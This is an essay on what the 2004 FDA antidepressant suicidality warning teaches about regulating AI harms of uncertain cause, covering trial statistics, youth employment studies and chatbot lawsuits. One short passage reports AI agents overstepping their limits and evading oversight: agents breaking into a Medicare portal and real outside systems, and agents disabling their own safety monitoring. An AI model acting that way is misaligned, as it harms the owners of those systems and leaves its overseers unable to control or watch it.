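# What the antidepressant boxed warning teaches about regulating AI harms whose cause is uncertain

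## The antidepressant warning and the terms needed to judge it

Doctors prescribe antidepressants for depression, anxiety and obsessive compulsive disorder. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered every antidepressant manufacturer to add a boxed warning about suicidality in children and adolescents to its labels. A boxed warning, also called a black box warning, is a short text inside a black border at the top of the label, and is the most prominent warning the FDA can require. Suicidality is the FDA's combined term for suicidal thinking and behaviour. It does not mean death by suicide, and nobody died by suicide in the trials behind the warning.

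Researchers still disagree about whether the warning protected young people or harmed them. That makes the episode useful to anyone who must respond to a suspected harm from an AI product before the cause is clear.

### From a television film to an FDA advisory

In October 2002 the BBC current-affairs series *Panorama* broadcast "Secrets of Seroxat", a film about paroxetine. Paroxetine (Seroxat in Britain, Paxil in the United States) is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, or SSRI, one of the newer antidepressants of which Prozac was the first. The film-makers claimed that the drug could cause self-harm or suicidal behaviour in some people, and that patients and doctors had not been properly warned. According to *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026), about 4.5 million people watched, and a second film in May 2003 presented patients' own stories. The University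 of Bristol (2006) reported that British doctors' reports of adverse reactions to paroxetine rose by 61 per cent after three *Panorama* programmes (the third was in October 2004), but by only 5 per cent after five regulatory announcements in the same period.

Khan and colleagues credit the films with bringing the matter to the FDA's attention, but Robert Temple, a senior official, testified to Congress for the FDA (2004) that its reviewers found the problem while reading an application from GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of paroxetine, to market the drug for children. Trials in children were available because Congress had been rewarding companies that ran them with extra market exclusivity. More of the children on paroxetine than on placebo, a dummy pill, had events recorded as "emotional lability". The reviewers found that this category included suicidal thoughts and attempts along with many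 other events, and they asked the company to separate out the suicidal thoughts and attempts.

The company's new analysis reached both countries in late May 2003, and Britain acted first. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2003), the record of the UK Parliament, by 10 June an expert group had reviewed the data and the government was announcing advice against paroxetine for depression in under-18s. A second answer in Hansard (2003), ten days later, said that self-harm and potentially suicidal behaviour were 1.5 to 3.2 times as likely on paroxetine as on placebo, with no evidence of benefit in that age group. On 19 June the FDA also recommended against paroxetine for depressed children, though it had not finished its evaluation, and in July it asked the makers of eight other antidepressants for similar data. By December the British regulator had ruled out every SSRI except Prozac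 for depression in under-18s.

The FDA did not go that far, but on 27 October 2003 it sent doctors an advisory, *Reports of Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* (2003), urging caution. Preliminary data suggested excess suicidality with several of the drugs, but the agency wanted more data and a public discussion. Newspapers and medical journals were by then reporting that young patients had killed themselves while taking antidepressants. The FDA called such reports "very difficult to interpret, in the absence of a control group", because untreated patients with depression also kill themselves.

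People inside the agency disagreed too. Early in 2004 one reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, concluded that the data were already enough to link the drugs to suicidality and to justify further action. His superiors wanted to wait until specialists at Columbia University had reclassified the events. In March, after a first meeting with outside advisers, the FDA asked the makers of ten antidepressants to add an ordinary warning that recommended close observation of patients of all ages. It acknowledged that it did not know whether the drugs increased suicidality. The Columbia group finished in July.

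### The committee vote of September 2004

Two advisory committees, one for psychiatric drugs and one for paediatrics, met jointly on 13 and 14 September 2004. FDA staff showed them pooled results from 24 trials, in which the risk of suicidality was about twice as high on the drugs as on placebo. The members agreed that the drugs raised the risk but found it harder to decide what to do about it. The FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004), the transcript of the second day, records the debate almost speaker by speaker.

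The members first considered a contraindication, a statement on the label that doctors should not use the drug for a given group. FDA staff explained that a specialist in Britain might still prescribe a contraindicated drug, while on an American label the term means that the drug should never be used for that group. Several members objected that some children do not respond to Prozac and would have nothing else to try, and the committees did not recommend a contraindication.

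They then voted 15 to 8 in favour of the boxed warning. The opponents mainly worried that it would reduce access to treatment. Matthew Rudorfer compared the 2 to 3 per cent increase in suicidality with the 15 per cent risk of suicide he cited for the untreated illness. Daniel Pine pointed to the shortage of child psychiatrists and expected the warning to deter the family doctors who were the only prescribers in some areas. Robert Gibbons was not persuaded that the risks outweighed the benefits.

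Among the supporters, Delbert Robinson argued that if 2 or 3 per cent of children might suffer a potentially fatal side effect, the information had to get out somehow. Robert Nelson said that doctors looked drugs up on handheld devices, where a boxed warning came first, and would miss anything lower down. Michael Fant thought that careful wording would leave thoughtful prescribers free to act. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the meeting, voted yes, expecting the box to make prescribing more difficult, raise the threshold for it, and force a conversation about risks, benefits and alternatives. The opponents expected a similar effect but disagreed with him about whether it was worth accepting.

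### What the box said, and what it was for

The FDA issued its order on 15 October 2004. *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* (2004), its advisory of that day, describes what the box had to contain. The first point is that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. Anyone considering one for a young patient "must balance the risk of increased suicidality with the clinical need". Patients starting treatment "should be observed closely for clinical worsening, suicidality, or unusual changes in behavior", and families should also watch for these signs and stay in touch with the prescriber. Each label also had to state which uses in children, if any, the FDA had approved for that drug. The order covered the whole class of more than thirty products, although the pooled trials had included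 only nine drugs.

The boxed warning asked doctors to monitor patients but did not tell them to stop prescribing. HealthDay's *Tough Warnings Ordered for All Antidepressants*, a news report on the order, reported that the new label "does not prohibit their use in children and adolescents". The reason for monitoring is clearest in a later reply from the FDA, which Khan and colleagues reprint. If a 15-year-old gets worse in the second week on a new drug, a doctor would naturally assume the dose is too low and raise it. But if the drug is causing the deterioration, raising the dose makes it worse. The FDA wanted doctors to consider that possibility.

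Norman Fost, a committee member who voted yes, had complained that "the word 'monitoring,' to me means nothing." He asked whether it meant a visit every week, a visit every two weeks or a phone call. The October advisory partly answered this by recommending daily observation by families and "frequent contact" with the physician, especially in the first months and whenever the dose changed, but it did not define "frequent."

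It is also unclear whether everyone who backed the box wanted only monitoring. In *Duty to Warn*, a short commentary, Goodman and Storch (2020) wrote that the intention was never to discourage appropriate prescribing. But Goodman had welcomed a higher threshold in 2004, and Joan Chesney, who chaired the paediatric committee, told the press that the box was meant to make doctors "think twice about prescribing the drugs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panels Urge Strong Warnings on Antidepressants*. These accounts are compatible if the members wanted to discourage careless prescribing and leave careful prescribing alone. Whether a few lines on a label can do that depends on how doctors and parents respond to them.

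Antidepressant labels carried the boxed warning from 2005, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. On 2 May 2007 the FDA proposed extending it to adults aged 18 to 24, according to the agency's *New Warnings Proposed for Antidepressants* (2007). The FDA based the proposal on a review of 295 trials with 77,000 adults. Among those aged 18 to 24, antidepressants led to about five more cases of suicidality per thousand people than placebo did. There was roughly no difference among those aged 25 to 64, and there were about six fewer cases among those aged 65 and over. The FDA also added a statement, missing from the 2004 box, that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

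Khan and colleagues argue that the warning led doctors to diagnose and treat depression less often, that thousands of young people died as a result, and that the FDA should remove the box. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), which Goodman and Storch were commenting on, answers that the warning is based on solid trial data and that the evidence that it caused harm is weak.

### The statistical terms

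Most of that dispute is about what each kind of study can show, so judging it requires a few terms. The examples below are invented.

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people to a product or a comparison by chance. Suppose 200 poor sleepers join a trial of a herbal tea, and coin tosses assign 100 to the herbal tea and 100 to an ordinary one. Over a month, 12 people in the herbal tea group have nightmares, compared with 6 in the other group. A coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's age, worries or history of bad dreams, so the groups should start out much alike, and the difference in nightmares must come from either the tea or luck.

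The *risk ratio* is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the comparison group. Here it is 12 per cent divided by 6 per cent, or 2. The *risk difference* is the exposed group's risk minus the comparison group's, which here is 6 percentage points, or six extra people with nightmares for every hundred tea drinkers. A headline can give a different impression depending on which measure it uses. If the risks had been two in a million and one in a million, the ratio would still be 2, but hardly anyone would need to worry about the extra risk. The FDA's summary figures for antidepressants were 4 per cent on the drugs and 2 per cent on placebo, which can be correctly described as either "double the risk" or "two more in every hundred".

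The difference between twelve people and six could easily be due to luck. A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that shows how much luck could have affected it. The usual 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the tea, the interval around the risk ratio of 2 runs from about 0.8 to 5.1. This range includes 1, which means no effect, so the tea may well be harmless. With the same percentages in a trial of 2,000 people, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.7. Statisticians call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes the value that means no effect.

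The pooled results before the 2004 committee were statistically significant. Thomas Laughren, who presented them, points out in the FDA transcript that every pooled confidence interval excluded 1. The same was not true of single trials, several of which had only one or two events in all. Khan and colleagues are therefore wrong about the pooled results when they write that the committee's data failed to reach significance.

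In an *observational study*, researchers record what people do without assigning them any treatment. Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 pensioners for a year, of whom 250 wear a knee brace. Of the wearers, 17 per cent have a fall, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The risk ratio is close to 3, which makes the brace look dangerous.

But people wear braces because their knees are bad. Suppose 200 of the 250 wearers have bad knees, compared with 100 of the other 750 people. Suppose also that the risk of a fall is 20 per cent with bad knees and 4 per cent with sound ones, whether or not the person wears a brace. The fall rates would then be the 17 and 6 per cent above, even though the brace has no effect. This is called *confounding by indication*: people use a product because they are already unwell, which makes the product look harmful. The problem is especially severe for antidepressants,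 because the illness that leads to the prescription is itself a cause of suicidality. Temple told Congress that in any given case one usually cannot tell whether a patient became suicidal because of the drug or despite it.

Last, the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a population regardless of the product. If one person in 10,000 has a heart attack in a given month, and a million people ride a city's buses that month, about 100 of the passengers will have one. Reports of those 100 cases would not show that buses cause heart attacks. Suicidal thoughts are far more common. Temple testified for the FDA that almost 20 per cent of American high school students think about suicide and about 9 per cent attempt it.

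A regulator judging a chatbot instead of a drug might have reports of people who harmed themselves after weeks of conversation with it. Some of them may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in distress. If the product has millions of users, the base rate alone would produce some such cases, even if the chatbot did no harm or did some good. The reports might look much the same if the chatbot had caused every case. In 2003 the FDA could at least go back to placebo-controlled trials in its own files. What should a regulator do when nobody can yet say whether the chatbot caused the harm?

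## Which AI harms resemble the antidepressant case

Some AI harms don't raise that question, because investigators can read in the logs what the system did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported four break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told the models they were taking a cybersecurity test in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems.

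A regulator needs no comparison group when an OpenAI agent breaks into Medicare, because the harm consists of the agent's own actions, which have no background rate. People can still disagree about why a model acted as it did. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, and the company had no satisfying explanation. Finding the explanation matters for repairing the model, but the regulator mostly needs prompt reports of such incidents and access to the logs. The antidepressant dispute is little help with either.

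Other harms have not happened, such as an epidemic from a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help. The FDA could pool 24 trials because children had already taken the drugs. No such data exist for these harms, so the case for acting has to rest on laboratory tests, analogy and theory.

The antidepressant case is mainly a guide to harms that already occur at a substantial rate without the product, where nobody knows how many cases the product adds. Examples include suicide, delusions and young people's failure to find jobs.

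Logs help much less with these cases. Suppose a man kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot. His family can read every message and still not know whether he would have killed himself without the chatbot. If it described a method of suicide, a regulator can still forbid such descriptions outright, without deciding whether this one caused his death. Complaints are more difficult when each message looks harmless. For example, it is hard to tell from the messages whether talking to a chatbot every night leaves a lonely person better off or lonelier.

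### Young workers and generative AI

The same problem arises in employment, where no illness is involved, and researchers in several countries have large datasets on it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, young people have had trouble finding work in occupations whose tasks generative AI can partly do, and many people blame AI.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used American records from the payroll company ADP. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a language model could take over their tasks. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every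 100 workers at the start, the more exposed groups ended with 89 and the others with 110, a shortfall of 19 per cent.

Several details suggest that AI plays a part. Older workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap, which is hard to explain if those occupations were simply in decline. Young people lost ground in occupations where Claude users mostly hand tasks over to it, but there was no such pattern in occupations where users mostly treat it as a helper. In the states that use Claude most, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 19 per cent, more than elsewhere.

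But occupations exposed to AI also tend to employ graduates. If the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' education, employers might be hiring fewer of them for that reason, and the effect would be wrongly attributed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved from 18 to 9 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval just included zero.

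That adjustment may remove too much, because education may be how AI affects these jobs. Generative AI is good at the written-down knowledge that people acquire through formal education. The researcher studying knee braces should adjust for bad knees, but here it is unclear whether to adjust, and a bigger payroll sample would not settle it. The authors treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

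The timing also makes it less certain that AI is the cause, because the occupations most exposed to it boomed early in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gains from the boom were gone by November 2022 and that the slide continued for more than three years afterward. This seems a good answer to the idea that employers were only correcting for the boom, but it doesn't show that AI caused the slide.

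Critics have offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reported research suggesting that remote work weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. In the payroll data, adjusting for interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduces it to 15 points. Another team, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for considerably more.

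The biggest reason for caution is probably the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, where the interval ran from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1-point advantage. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this, but the 19 per cent figure comes from a set of ADP's clients, which are larger than the average American firm, and it may not hold for the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and call their findings descriptive, not causal. The title of their announcement, *No Widespread Displacement, but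 the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), is less careful.

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, studied hiring on permanent contracts in France. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The gap is smaller among older workers, as Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reported. But Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

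The French and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the French 28 per cent is a fall in hires and the American 11 per cent is a fall in the number of people in work. Young people in France also left permanent jobs less often, with endings down 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. If fewer of a firm's young translators leave, it can hire fewer and still finish the year with as many as it had, although people looking for a first job will find fewer openings. The comparison between firms also covers employees of all ages, so a loss among the youngest could easily be hidden in the total. By early 2026 two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, according to a survey by Genre and Parpais, so comparing firms largely means comparing heavy users with light users.

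Statistics Canada was more sceptical that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring. It published early results in January, in *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), and a study it released in November found little evidence for the claim, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In the American sample, the less exposed jobs gained young workers, which makes the exposed ones stand out. If hiring falls in both kinds of job, the more likely cause is something that affects both, such as a weak economy, though a modest effect of AI on top of that would be hard to see.

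The Nordic results are also mixed. In 2025, 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15 per cent, so any effect ought to appear there early. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers tried three methods and found no evidence that young workers were particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their* (Örebro University, 2026) attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but also describes young people losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises.

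All this is consistent with AI having reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, by less than the American headline suggests and by amounts that vary between countries. It is also consistent, though less easily, with AI having had almost no effect. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) still described the net effect on total employment as uncertain. A minister who had to decide today would be roughly where the FDA was in October 2003, with a signal (a pattern that suggests harm before anyone has established the cause) and several explanations for it. Unlike the FDA, the minister would have no trials to consult, because no government will randomly assign employers to go without AI.

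### How a chatbot differs from a drug

A regulator worried about chatbots and mental health faces the same kind of uncertainty, but chatbots differ from drugs in important ways, some of which make regulation easier.

Unlike a drug, a chatbot changes after release. The paroxetine on sale in 2004 was the same compound that children had taken in the trials, so the trial results still applied to it. A chatbot's maker can replace the underlying model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it a memory of past conversations, all under the same product name. If a trial takes a year, its results may apply to a version that nobody can use any more. This makes it harder to judge what caused a harm, and a regulator would need at least a dated record of every version. But a chatbot is also much easier to fix. A drug maker can't remove a side effect from a molecule, but a company that finds its chatbot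 agreeing with users' delusions can try to correct this for everyone within days. It can also give the correction to a random half of users first and see whether it works.

Chatbot use has no fixed dose either. One person asks two questions a week and another talks to it for five hours a night. Confounding by indication is worse than with a drug, because users set the dose from hour to hour and can raise it on their worst nights. But the regulator can measure use more accurately, because a chatbot's logs record the time of every message, while patients forget tablets and misreport how many they took. The chatbot's maker can also enforce a limit on use, which a doctor cannot do after handing over a month's supply of pills.

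The FDA wrote its boxed warning largely for prescribers, and a chatbot usually has no prescriber. An on-screen warning goes straight to the user, who may be a distressed 15-year-old, and nobody is responsible for noticing if that user gets worse in the second week. There is also no medical record of the user's condition before they started, which researchers would badly want. These gaps make the regulator's task harder, but there is one advantage: protection need not depend on thousands of busy doctors interpreting a label as intended. The regulator can require the maker to build safeguards into the product, and can then test whether they are there.

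People also use the same chatbot for homework, computer code and grief, which makes it difficult to say who is at risk. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in every 1,000 people who confided in it, and one user in 50 did so, the risk across all users would be one in 50,000. The maker could truthfully publish that reassuring number. Weighing benefits against harms is also difficult, because helping one teenager with algebra does not obviously offset harm to another. But a regulator can treat a chatbot's uses separately, which is impossible with the effects of a pill. It could set rules for companion chatbots, meaning systems that people use for continuing personal or emotional conversation, or for that kind of conversation on a general-purpose chatbot, without restricting homework help.

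Finally, the company that makes a chatbot holds the usage data. Pharmacies and insurers keep their own records of who collected which drug, so researchers can study antidepressants without the manufacturer's help. Outsiders have no comparable records for chatbots, and a company has an obvious motive not to examine its own logs too closely. GlaxoSmithKline also had to answer the FDA's questions because it wanted the agency's approval, but a company that needs no licence to release a chatbot can decline to answer unless a law obliges it to.

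Such a law could give the regulator a far more detailed record of use than prescriptions ever provided, but the regulator would still need data on users' health outcomes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had employment outcomes for millions of workers but could not tell which employers had adopted AI, because the firms in their data were anonymous. A chatbot company has the reverse problem, since it knows what each user typed but usually doesn't know whether that person was later hospitalized. Finding out would require linking the conversations to health records, and many users would reasonably object to that.

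## Turning alarming reports into countable events

In 2003 the FDA had plenty of trials but no reliable count of the suicidal events in them. The doctors running the trials had recorded what patients said and did, and each company had sorted those records into its own categories. One young patient slapped herself in the face, and the incident was labeled a suicide attempt. An 11-year-old held a knife to his wrist, threatened to harm himself and was hospitalized, but his case was labeled worsening depression. If the FDA had added up the companies' labels, it could have raised a false alarm or missed a real danger.

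### From 427 narratives to 89 cases

The FDA first asked the makers of nine antidepressants to search their trial databases for text such as "suic", "overdos" and "self-harm". This search found 114 possibly suicidal events, but it could only find those described using the search terms. The agency therefore widened the search to every accidental injury, overdose and serious event, including hospital admissions, which brought the total to 427. For each event, the company wrote a short narrative based on the trial's forms and sometimes hospital records.

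Researchers at Columbia University then recruited nine outside experts on suicide and gave each narrative to three of them. The experts sorted the events into eight categories, now known as the Columbia classification. To count as a suicide attempt, an event had to involve self-injury and at least some intention to die. Separate categories covered preparing for an attempt, thinking about suicide, self-injury without suicidal intent, self-injury with unknown intent, and reports with too little information to judge. If a patient denied wanting to die, the experts could still infer intent from the circumstances.

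All three experts initially agreed on 366 of the 427 narratives and settled the rest by discussion. Four FDA reviewers who were not suicide specialists later classified a sample of the narratives, with difficult ones added, and matched the experts 89 per cent of the time. This suggests that the categories did not depend on the judgement of a few specialists.

The experts also worked blind. Before the experts saw a narrative, the FDA and the Columbia group removed from it the name of the drug, the company, the diagnosis, any other medicines and the company's own label for the event. The experts didn't know whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo. Because the narratives included hundreds of ordinary accidents, an expert also couldn't assume that every one was there on suspicion of suicide.

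Without blinding, a coder's suspicions can bias the count. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients on a drug and 2,000 on placebo, and each group has 40 clear cases of suicidality and 20 ambiguous ones. A coder who suspects the drug and can see who took it counts 15 of the ambiguous cases in the drug group but only 5 in the placebo group. The totals are then 55 and 45, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.2 even though the drug had no effect. A blinded coder will also misjudge some ambiguous cases, but has no way of favouring one group.

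The experts judged 260 of the 427 events to be unrelated to suicidality. The FDA then left out events that did not belong in its comparison and counted each patient only once, by the most serious event, which left 109 cases. A publicly funded trial called TADS added 11, for a total of 120. Of these, 89 met the FDA's primary definition, which covered suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicidal thoughts. The agency also ran a worst-case analysis that included self-injury of unknown intent and the unclear reports.

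The experts added 26 events to the companies' 114 and removed 12. They found more suicidality overall but far fewer suicide attempts, 34 compared with the companies' 78. When the FDA used the new classification, its estimate of the drugs' risk to depressed children fell somewhat and the confidence interval narrowed.

The experts still saw only what the companies had put in the narratives, a weakness that blinding could not fix.

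### Study 329

Counts can change a lot even within one group of patients. Study 329 compared paroxetine with an older antidepressant, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline, ran the trial from 1994 to 1998, and Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury and colleagues, 2015) counted again from the company's documents. The table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in each count.

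| Count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 2 |

The counts differ even though the patients are the same, partly because the company's coding system put most of the suicidal events under "emotional lability", the vague heading that had caught the FDA reviewers' attention. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original descriptions without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also counted events during the taper, when patients were coming off the pills. The company had assigned those events to a later phase of the study. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that someone who handled the taper differently, or disagreed about three of the cases, could reach other totals.

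The risk ratios from the three counts are about 4.7, 6.5 and 5.1. With only one or two cases on placebo, none of them is worth much. But the risk difference more than doubles, from 4 to nearly 10 percentage points. Anyone trying to weigh the drug's harms against its benefits would want to know which of those is right, and the answer depends partly on whether a patient who becomes suicidal while stopping a drug should count against it. (It seems reasonable that they should, since everyone who starts the drug must eventually stop.)

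The reanalysis also showed how limited "access to the data" can be in practice. GlaxoSmithKline made all the patients' forms available, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that effectively only one person could read them. Le Noury and colleagues therefore checked the forms of 93 patients, mainly those who had withdrawn from the study. At least 1,000 pages were missing, but the team still found 23 adverse events of various kinds in the paroxetine group that were not in the company's listing.

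### Why the depression scales showed nothing

At scheduled visits, a rater also interviewed each patient and filled in a depression scale, which usually included an item about suicide. These items did not confirm the event reports. In GlaxoSmithKline's paediatric trials of paroxetine, blinded reviewers found suicide-related events in 3.4 per cent of patients on the drug and 0.9 per cent on placebo, as Spielmans and colleagues report, but the suicide items showed no difference between the groups. Robert Gibbons, who had opposed the boxed warning as a committee member, later used such an item in a reanalysis of Prozac trials and concluded that the drug did not increase suicidality in young people.

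Spielmans and colleagues think the items are bad at detecting the problem. Robert Temple of the FDA said much the same, that a depression scale is "not where it shows up". Raters also failed to ask adequate follow-up questions in 81 per cent of the recorded interviews from two antidepressant trials in adults, and there is little reason to think that raters did better with children. Even with good interviews, a scale can miss a real effect. If a drug makes many patients slightly less suicidal and a few much more so, the drug and placebo groups can have similar average scores. A patient who takes an overdose between visits and leaves the trial may also never complete the next scale.

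The event reports may instead have been biased. Most trials did not ask patients systematically about suicidal events, so a report depended on the patient bringing the subject up. Patients on the drug had more side effects, so they were in contact with the clinic more often and had more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Some may have mentioned such thoughts for the first time because they were feeling better. With a scale, every patient at least gets the same question on the same schedule. Some newer trials used an interview designed to assess suicide risk, which grew out of the Columbia work, and a review of three of these trials found no excess of suicidal events on the drugs. Spielmans and colleagues object that one of the three trials counted two events under placebo even though the patients had already switched to the drug, escitalopram.

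Reporting bias may plausibly explain some of the extra suicidal thoughts. It is a weaker explanation for overdoses and hospital admissions, which tend to come to light however often a patient talks to the clinic. The scale results therefore don't invalidate the event reports, but they suggest that investigators should have asked every patient properly about suicidal thoughts and behavior from the start.

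### The chatbot reports

With chatbots, regulators are still at the stage of newspaper stories, lawsuits and doctors' letters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that long, intimate conversations with the app's chatbots led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to die by suicide. The parties settled *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, so the case produced no verdict on the cause of Sewell's death. Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

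In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. These claims could all be true alongside OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

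The Raine case is still pending. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including this one, be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter law on defective products.

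States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The October complaints cover suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Adding such different harms together would not give a meaningful number, though grouping them may be sensible in a lawsuit.

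The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how common the harm is. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and reach a lawyer. One organisation, Tech Justice Law, had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI before it helped file four more in October. Publicity also affects how many cases are reported, as it did when British doctors' reports about paroxetine jumped after the *Panorama* films. The lawsuits could represent nearly all the serious cases or a tiny fraction of them, and some may involve people the chatbot did not harm.

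Clinicians have collected cases too. A group at King's College London gathered more than a dozen, mostly from press reports and online forums. The users had come to believe, for example, that they had a special mission or were talking to a godlike being. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose notes suggested possible harm, most often worsening delusions. They also found patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

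The Danish search closely resembles the FDA's first search for word fragments and shares its limitation. It could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and somebody wrote it down, and until recently few psychiatrists would have thought to ask. So 38 is probably an undercount of patients whose chatbot use worried their doctors. It could still be an overcount of patients whom chatbots harmed, because people becoming psychotic often build their delusions out of whatever is around them.

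### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI can search the conversations themselves. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

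These figures include users who would have been distressed without the chatbot, so they can't be used to count the people it harmed. They are still useful for judging how much is at stake if the chatbot responds badly.

Even as a count of distress, a weekly figure of 0.15 per cent is hard to interpret. The share over a year is also 0.15 per cent if the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, but close to 8 per cent if different people do each week. The FDA avoided this ambiguity by counting each patient once over a trial of known length.

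Small detection errors also matter more when the event is rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and that a company's software detects all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 2,500 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly. If the company changes the software and it now wrongly flags two in every thousand, the published figure will rise by 40 per cent even though the users have not changed. A regulator comparing this year's figure with last year's would need to know that the software and the definition had stayed the same.

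### A Columbia procedure for chatbots

A regulator could use much of the Columbia classification unchanged, since a suicide attempt is the same event whether or not a chatbot was involved. Delusions would need new categories. Coders would have to distinguish a fixed false belief from an eccentric hobby, fiction writing or role-play. They would also need a category for reports with too little information, and would probably use it often.

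The definition of an event should cover what happened to the person, not what the chatbot did. If an event counts only when the chatbot also gave a bad reply, every event on the list will seem to implicate the chatbot, and the count can't help determine whether the chatbot caused the harm. The Columbia experts classified what patients had done without judging whether a drug had caused it.

Blinding reviewers is harder with chatbots than it was with antidepressants. The FDA could delete the word "paroxetine" from a narrative, but the chatbot's replies are half of the transcript. Dividing the work between two teams would partly solve this. One team would see the user's messages and any medical records, with references to the product removed, and decide what happened to the user. The other would judge the chatbot's replies without knowing the outcome.

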